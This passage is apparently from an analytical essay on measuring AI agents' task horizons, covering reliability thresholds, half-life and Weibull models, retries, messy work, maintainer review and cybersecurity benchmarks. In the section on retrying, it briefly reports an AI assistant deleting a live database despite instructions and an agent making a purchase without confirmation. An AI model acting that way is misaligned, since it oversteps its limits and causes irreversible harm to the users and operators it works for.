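METR uses 50% because that estimate draws on tasks the agent passes about as often as it fails, so every run is informative. At 99%, nearly every run succeeds and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. If one task in 100 is broken, an agent that would otherwise score 99% scores about 98%, which doubles its measured failure rate. METR explains on its results page that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, making them harder to design and to time people on. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%.

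Critics reply that the thresholds METR can't measure are the ones that matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes its standards from industries where failures can kill people. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Few office jobs need reliability near that level, but an agent that handles 100 customer requests a week with 99% success still gets about one wrong every week, and someone has to find the mistake.

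### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate the horizons that METR can't measure. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. To finish a two-hour task, the agent has to get through the first hour and then the second, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

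S = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and h corresponds to their half-life. Setting S equal to a chosen success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

t = h × log2(1/p)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours, because the multiplier for 80%, log2(1/0.8), is 0.322. For 99% the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives a horizon of 23 minutes. The horizon is 2.3 minutes for 99.9%, and each additional nine in the success rate divides it by ten.

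Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord also uses the model to calculate that, with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months.

METR's measurements suggest that Ord's model somewhat overestimates 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, the 27-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours, instead of 8.7. Ord knew that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, not the third or so that his model predicts, but he considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

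### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Hamilton (2026), in a reanalysis of METR's data, tested Ord's assumption with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when a risk may change over time:

S = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's model when k is 1, and when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Ord accepted the result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts most agents at around 0.6 and concludes that they do better than his model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones.

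The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The logistic column uses METR's formula with the 0.6 slope from the earlier example.

| Success rate | Constant risk (k = 1) | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
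| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, each doing better for seven models. The curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. Ord notes that at a 99% success rate, the fitted Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, a larger gap than in the table. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

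The curves also can't show whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the risk is constant within each task. The agent completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62% of two-hour tasks. The second figure would be 56% if all tasks were alike, but it is higher because nearly all the failures are among the hard tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall with task length, although it never changes within a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves can't rule it out. Hamilton's low figure for humans has a similar weakness, since METR's testers differed in ability.

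Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, running a one-hour task four times is as risky as running an equally hard four-hour task once. The length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. On this evidence, the risk rises as a task goes on.

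But this inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao's own experiments show can be false. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic and ran each one eight times at each of two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. A second model did worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

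Neither model used tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's agents. Still, a long task can be harder from the start, and METR's results don't separate this difficulty from mistakes that build up along the way. Ord's model is a useful rule of thumb at an 80% success rate, where the curves differ by about a factor of two. At 99% they differ far more, and nobody knows which is right.

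### Whether the 80% horizon keeps pace

Up to early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR still describes the trends as "very similar" on its results page.

Some later models fit this pattern less well. Ord noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while figures in METR's March note on modelling choices imply an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Over that year, the best 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only a little more than fourfold, although the figures come from different task suites.

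Much of this widening may come from the shape of METR's curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening along its whole length, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. The gap shrank to less than fivefold, which is normal for earlier models. Errors in the human times also widen the gap. Correcting them might raise 80% horizons by around 20% and cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR considers both figures very uncertain.

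Using one slope for all agents predicts held-out results best, but it can't show whether 80% horizons have kept pace with 50% horizons, because it fixes the ratio between them in advance. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report can't show this either, because it is for 50% horizons. The evidence suggests that 80% horizons have grown quickly but may have fallen somewhat further behind since 2025.

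If 50% horizons doubled every 3.6 months and 80% horizons every 5.5 months, a fivefold gap between them would grow to about 25-fold in two years. People could try agents on ever longer jobs, but the jobs they could trust agents with would lengthen much more slowly. The broad reading of METR's chart treats reliability as a fixed delay, but in this case the delay would keep growing.

Failures on easy tasks may distort the 80% horizon, but they almost entirely determine the 99% horizon. Under Ord's formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes and a success rate of at least 99.6% on tasks of up to four minutes. Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 98% of those tasks. Unless broken tasks caused many of the failures, its real 99% horizon was below four minutes.

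### Consistency across repeated runs

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that completes a job today will complete it again tomorrow. Researchers test this by running each task several times and comparing how often the agent succeeds at least once with how often it succeeds every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. If its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

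*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applied this test to 507 business tasks, running each agent 20 times on every task. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its average chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was 18%. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 5, reached 48%.

GPT-6 Astra came second, with a 47% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, although it succeeded in only 58% of single runs. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. It was therefore dependable on nearly half of the tasks and averaged roughly one success in five on the others. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 had succeeded in 46% of single runs and had a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row. Between the two models, single-run success on this benchmark rose by about a quarter, while the chance of 20 successes in a row roughly quadrupled.

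Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. They ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks and scored them on twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measure different things and partly because Rabanser and colleagues tested earlier models. Getting the same result on every run counts for one-ninth of their overall score, and an agent that always fails a task gets full marks for consistency on that task. The rest of the score depends, among other things, on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, whether its costs vary, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. An agent could therefore become dependable on many more tasks while its overall score barely changed.

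Some of these other measures matter a good deal for autonomy. One is whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Another is whether the agent is less confident on the tasks it goes on to fail. An agent that fails a fifth of its jobs but flags which ones is much easier to leave unsupervised than one that fails a tenth without warning.

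### What checking and retrying can fix

METR's March note mentions research suggesting that people also fail one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks, so a 99.9% success threshold would rule out most people working alone. Organisations cope by checking work and redoing what is wrong, and agents could do the same.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, its attempts are independent, and someone can always tell a good result from a bad one. The chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.5^n, so an agent allowed seven attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. On average it needs about two attempts.

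Checking the work in stages takes even less work. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes a one-hour stage 97.5% of the time. Suppose a 27-hour job consists of 27 such stages, each checked at the end and retried once if it contains a mistake. The chance of failing a stage twice is 0.06%, so the agent completes the whole job 98% of the time instead of 50%. The retries add only about 3% to the work.

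Zhao's experiment gives this idea some support. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and had to do only the next 24 steps, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain, but someone had to supply a result known to be correct.

In practice, attempts at the same task are often not independent. Even with a perfect check and unlimited retries, GPT-5 could complete only about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, because it failed the rest on every run. GPT-5.2 failed all 20 runs on 77 of the 507 business tasks, so retries could have raised its success rate from 46% to at most 85%.

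Other tests show even less benefit from retrying. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, gave them three attempts at each task. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra solved each one either in all three attempts or in none, so a retry would never have helped. On another type, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task in all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur.

A weak check also limits the benefit of retrying. Suppose the check accepts every correct result but also accepts 20% of wrong ones. If the agent has a 50% success rate and keeps trying until something passes, 17% of the accepted results will be wrong, however many attempts it makes. For that share to fall below 1%, the check has to catch about 99% of wrong results. On tasks that the agent can't do at all, the chance that the check has accepted a wrong result rises with each retry, from 20% after one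 attempt to 79% after seven.

Relying on retries also means assuming that a failed attempt does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe how the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. A second attempt doesn't undo either mistake. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over 100 attempts, and every retry adds to the risk.

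Software suits this approach unusually well because automatic tests catch many faults and programmers can restore an earlier version. An agent that pays invoices or writes to customers has no such protection unless someone builds it. A company can limit what the agent may spend or let it rehearse on a copy of the records. It can also require approval before every payment, but then a person has to stay involved.

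## Well-specified tasks and messy work

Automatic tests make agents' mistakes in software easier to catch, but they also limit which tasks METR can put in its suite. Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their original tasks were tidier than real work often is, a difference METR calls messiness. A program scored every result, which left little room for tasks that call for value judgements. Agents never had to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks required agents to ration a scarce resource or penalized a single mistake, and the environment usually changed only when the agent acted. Messy work follows the same trend with a delay if messiness only lowers agents' success rates, but the trend is a poor guide to most jobs if messiness also makes agents improve more slowly.

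### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features, each worth one point. A task got a point if, for example, the agent had a fixed number of guesses, an early mistake could permanently lower its score, or an opponent would exploit weak play. It also got a point if the agent had no easy way to check its answer, or if the instructions left the scoring unclear in a way that affected what the agent should do.

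The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while keeping queries to a minimum. In another task, the agent had a document explaining an unfamiliar programming interface, but even successful agents typically guessed at the commands first and opened the document only after an error.

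Progress was about equally fast on messy and clean tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If METR had made the messier half its headline result, as Witkin wanted, the published horizons would have been shorter, but this evidence suggests their growth rate would have changed much less than their length.

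These results are dated, since the newest models in the analysis are from spring 2025. The researchers also chose features they expected to be difficult for the agents of that time, and they warn that adjustments based on the scores may work less well for much later models.

A bigger limitation is that a program also scored the messier tasks. The comparison therefore shows that agents improved at coping with opponents, scarce resources and unclear instructions when a program could check the result, but not whether they improved as fast at work that only a person can judge.

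Messiness can also hinder people more than it hinders agents. Kwa and colleagues modified a task of finding a fact in a collection of research papers by replacing the folder and file names with meaningless ones and no longer naming the report that contained the answer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the name used in the question, which differed slightly from the report's actual name, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. The agent would benefit twice under METR's measure, because it succeeded more often on a task that now counted as more than twice as long.

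### Work that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

When a program can't fully judge a piece of work, researchers can use holistic scoring, in which a person decides whether the whole piece is usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this with automatic scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without breaking up an emoji. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without showing it the maintainers' tests.

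The agent passed those tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, one per task, and judged that none was usable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules or had similar faults. One also got the main function wrong, an error the maintainers' tests had missed.

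The agent had still done a good part of the work. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the average task took from scratch. Across all 15 submissions, the estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes. These figures are rough because METR's researchers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the maintainers' solutions. Both projects also have very strict standards, and a small company writing software for its own use might have accepted some of the code.

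A pass rate of 38% on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is about what METR would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon, so the tasks were not unusually hard by METR's standard. The agent fell short on requirements that the tests didn't cover.

In a larger study of newer models, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

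They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences in taste between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests.

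Poor style was a common reason for rejection, but the maintainers also found changes that broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. An agent that needs feedback or more detailed instructions can still save a developer time, but it isn't yet doing the job alone.

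SWE-bench Verified has become less useful since then. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different benchmark because this one was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, because a model that had memorized the original human solution would tend to do well on both.

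### Why training may favour checkable tasks

Critics of the broad reading trace this gap to how companies train agents. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, so scoring has to be fast and cheap. A program can test thousands of versions of a function overnight, but a company training a model to choose research projects might wait months to learn whether one choice was good. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

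Companies can train their models on any task a program can grade, as Kwa warned, so METR's suite may consist largely of the kind of work agents improve at fastest. If so, its trend overstates progress on other kinds of work.

Newer results fit this explanation. METR (2026) reported in June that AI companies' agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. Examples included rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. These challenges differ from the software projects in other ways besides being harder to check, so the contrast is suggestive but can't isolate the effect of training.

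The studies of code review fit less well, because programs can detect some of the faults that reviewers found. Programmers routinely use automatic tools to check formatting and measure how much of the code their tests cover, and a company could add both to the training score. Agents have also improved in ways that the SWE-bench tests don't measure. In the maintainers' reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains over Claude Opus 4, released a few months earlier, were mostly in code quality.

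Companies can also have a second language model grade the work against written criteria. METR's 2025 comparison identifies an important open question, which is whether language models can judge messy work well enough to train other models on it. If they can, the gap is less likely to last. This kind of grading should help most with work that a careful reader can recognise as good, such as documentation or a clear report, and least with work whose quality nobody can judge yet. For example, a grader that can't predict which research project will succeed can't be used to train another model to choose one.

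### A fixed penalty or a slower slope

Messy work could affect the trend in two ways. It could divide every agent's horizon by the same number, which is a fixed penalty, or it could make horizons double less often, which is a slower slope. A fixed penalty delays the trend by a constant amount:

delay = doubling time × log2(penalty)

The tenfold gap in the earlier example is a penalty of this kind. Closing it takes about 3.32 doublings, since log2(10) is 3.32. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about 12 months, and it ranges from 7 to 16 months across METR's 95% interval for the doubling time.

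A slower slope has a very different effect. The table continues the example for two years. Both messy cases start with the same tenfold penalty, but in the last column horizons double only every 7.2 months. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Time from now | METR's tasks | Messy work, fixed penalty | Messy work, slower slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 hours | 2.7 hours (12 months behind) | 2.7 hours (12 months behind) |
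| 12 months | 270 hours | 27 hours (12 months behind) | 8.6 hours (18 months behind) |
| 24 months | 2,700 hours | 270 hours (12 months behind) | 27 hours (24 months behind) |

Under the slower slope, the gap between METR's tasks and messy work grows from tenfold to a hundredfold in two years. Measuring agents only at the start would not distinguish the two cases.

Kwa and colleagues' forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting horizon. Starting from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculate that agents would reach a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add about 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

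The messiness scores give a rough idea of how large a fixed penalty might be. One extra point of messiness lowers success from 50% to 42%. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, this has the same effect as making a task about 1.45 times longer, which means a delay of about two months at the current doubling time. A research paper with a score of 9 is about six points messier than METR's average task. That is equivalent to making the task nine times longer and implies a delay of nearly a year. With a score of 15, the multiplier would be nearly ninety and the delay about two years. These estimates assume that every point has the same effect, even at scores above those of any task in the original suite.

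Some penalties would prevent growth in the horizon for usable work, not just delay it. Suppose reviewers reject half of the work that passes its tests, however short the task is. Even an agent that passed every test would produce usable work only half the time, so its 50% horizon for usable work would stay close to zero while its measured horizon grew from hours to weeks. For the usable horizon to follow the measured one after a delay, the rejected share has to fall as models improve. The gains in code quality suggest that it can, though they come from one benchmark.

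Direct evidence on the slope is mixed. In the maintainers' study, models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on the automatic tests. METR considers this weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. Scores from the Sphinx maintainer rose about 21 points a year more slowly than the test scores, while scores from the scikit-learn maintainers rose 12 points a year faster.

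The most recent result favours a fixed penalty. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, but doubling times were similar for both. This is only indirect evidence about messiness, because a costly task isn't necessarily a messy one. But it agrees with the older comparison of messier and cleaner tasks, and it covers much more capable models.

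A roughly constant delay is therefore the best guess for moderately messy work that still has a checkable result. For work that only people can judge, researchers have too few measurements to estimate a growth rate. METR's November tests included one such task, designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful. That result shows a large gap, but nobody can calculate a growth rate until some models succeed.

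## Whether the trend holds outside software

METR's suites can't show whether agents are also improving at mathematics, driving or graphic design. Several groups have applied the time horizon to other fields. Horizons there have also mostly doubled every few months, but they range from minutes to hours. In some fields the measure doesn't work because longer tasks are no harder for agents, and much human work has no horizon estimate.

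### METR's estimates for other fields

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks beyond its own suite. They included mathematics problems (AIME and MATH), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), programming contests (LiveCodeBench), tasks on websites and in desktop programs (WebArena and OSWorld), questions about videos (Video-MME), and Tesla's self-driving software. The median doubling time was about four months, which is about eightfold growth a year. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 months (28-fold a year) to 17 months (1.6-fold a year).

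Most of these benchmarks lacked a measured human time for every task, so METR had to work backwards from scores and rougher information about task lengths. Rearranging its success curve shows how this is possible:

log2 h = log2 t + ln(P / (1 − P)) / b

Here P is the share of tasks the agent solves, t is their typical length, b is the slope and h is the horizon. OSWorld, for example, tests simple jobs on a computer screen. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73% of its tasks, taking a median of about 112 seconds, and that the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. If every task took 112 seconds and the slope were 0.6, a score of 40% would mean a horizon of about 70 seconds.

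The horizon estimate depends fairly little on the assumed slope when an agent scores near 50%. Halving the slope gives a horizon of 44 seconds, and doubling it gives 89 seconds. But an agent that scored 90% on the same tasks would have a horizon of 24 minutes with a slope of 0.6, 5 hours with half that slope, and 7 minutes with double. When agents have almost solved a benchmark, the estimate depends mostly on the slope researchers assume.

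METR found horizons in mathematics roughly as long as those in software, which were then about an hour and a half. The AIME contest gives people three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, so horizons of that length are much longer than the time allowed for a typical problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares the logistic curve with one like Ord's half-life model. The models rank almost identically under both curves, and the horizons are of the same order of magnitude.

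Contest problems can no longer show the limit of what AI can do in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or write it so that a computer can check every step. This isn't a task horizon, which is based on how long a person would take, but the work is far larger than any contest problem.

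Computer use was the clearest case of horizons that were much shorter than in software, by a factor of 40 to 100, but grew at a similar pace. An agent that could complete a programming task that takes a person an hour could fail to change a setting in a menu. That was the gap in mid-2025, and it has probably narrowed since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the computer-use test. This score can't be converted into a reliable horizon without knowing how long the new tasks take people, and even with those times the estimate would be very uncertain because the score is so close to the maximum.

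Tesla's driving system had a horizon roughly comparable to those in software, but it improved much more slowly, at a rate near the bottom of METR's range. The horizon also measures something different in driving. A more skilled person can't drive a one-hour route faster, so the horizon is roughly how long the car can go before someone has to intervene. Under Ord's model, a car with a one-hour horizon would need help on 29% of half-hour commutes. Progress in driving is almost entirely progress in reliability, which may be why it looks so different from the growth of software horizons.

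For questions about videos, the video's length hardly predicted difficulty. A person who has to watch a one-hour film to answer a question needs an hour, even if the answer depends on a single scene. Models can therefore appear to have long horizons without doing anything that resembles an hour of connected work. Epoch AI describes the same effect with text, where models quickly find facts in documents that would take most people days to read.

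### Cybersecurity

Several groups have estimated horizons for offensive cybersecurity (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks with tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. It found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes for the best models, when METR's software horizon was well over an hour. In a discussion of the work, Peters accepted that his estimates of human times could explain much of the gap. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) adds that the models had only one attempt at each task.

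A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar growth rate but a very different horizon length. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, gives a horizon of 3.2 hours for the best models. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Clark's newsletter, the researchers built a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

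Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, but only about eight months separate Peters's results from the release of the models that Lyptus found strongest. At the growth rate Lyptus found, horizons would have risen about 2.6-fold in that time. The remaining twelvefold difference must come mainly from the tasks, the human completion times and the test set-up. Careful researchers applying the same method to the same field can evidently get horizons that differ about tenfold, even when they find similar growth rates.

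The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed published account of how doubling-time estimates change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its headline horizons at an 80% success threshold. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

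AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, so 80% horizons have been growing quickly in both fields.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend and close to the top of its scale. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI says it can't yet tell whether these models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

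The amount of text that an agent may process also has a large effect on its measured horizon. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, partly because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It found that newer models benefit more from larger budgets, so a fixed limit probably understates both the horizons and their growth. In the Lyptus study, increasing the budget alone raised one horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, another online summary. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's recent rate.

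AISI's more realistic tests suggest that these gains go beyond short exercises. In simulated attacks on small company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. But both networks were undefended, and the agent started with access to them.

The cybersecurity results are good evidence that METR's trend isn't specific to its own tasks, but weak evidence that it holds across different kinds of work. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and AISI describes software engineering as a related skillset. In both fields, agents mostly work with code and commands, and a program can check whether they succeeded.

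### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work much further from software. Its benchmark contains 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already done the work. The freelancers reported a median working time of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

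An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues chose holistic scoring because work could meet every item on a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

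In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The evaluators found that 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Agent | Automation rate | Source |
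|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Better set-ups account for part of the rise. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers the results up to Fable 5, each agent had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. These additions make the scores a worse measure of the models alone, but a company that deployed agents would use the same methods.

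The rise in agents' scores on these projects is among the better evidence for the broad reading of METR's chart, because no program can yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3% of its work. If agents improved only where a program could grade them, progress on these projects should have been much slower. But some early faults, such as empty files and videos that were too short, were easy to detect automatically, so companies could have trained agents to avoid them without improving their taste.

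### Why a success rate is not a horizon

Converting the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% into a doubling time requires assumptions about project length and the success curve. If every project took the median 11.5 hours and the curve had a slope of 0.6, Manus would have a horizon of 10 minutes and Fable 5.2 one of 7.7 hours. That would be 5.5 doublings in just over a year, or one about every 2.3 months.

The calculated horizon depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.1, Manus's horizon would be less than a millionth of a second and Fable 5.2's would be about an hour. With a slope of zero, the formula divides by zero. The Center for AI Safety found that the slope was close to zero, because the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Success doesn't fall to 50% at any length, so the agents have no horizon on this work. The Center thinks longer tasks are harder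 in areas such as coding, but not across freelance work as a whole.

The skills a job requires explain the flat pattern better than its length does. If most of the remaining failures came from losing track of long projects, success would fall with length. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A designer and a composer might each need ten hours for a project, but an agent may have the abilities for only one of the two.

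This counts against using METR's number as a measure of general autonomy, though the rising automation rate supports the claim that agents are becoming more broadly useful. Knowing that an advertisement takes 20 hours to make is little help in predicting whether an agent can make it. The agent's skill with video is a better guide.

### Work without an estimate

Researchers have chosen fields for horizon estimates largely because those fields are easy to test. METR's July 2025 study mostly used existing benchmarks, and people build benchmarks where they can define success. A median across the study's nine benchmarks also differs from a median across human work. Two of the benchmarks covered mathematics problems and one covered driving, although far more people drive for a living than solve contest problems.

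Even the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform from which most of its projects came. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, so tutoring and project management are missing. They also left out back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on a web page. Agents are good at programming, so not every exclusion makes them look more capable.

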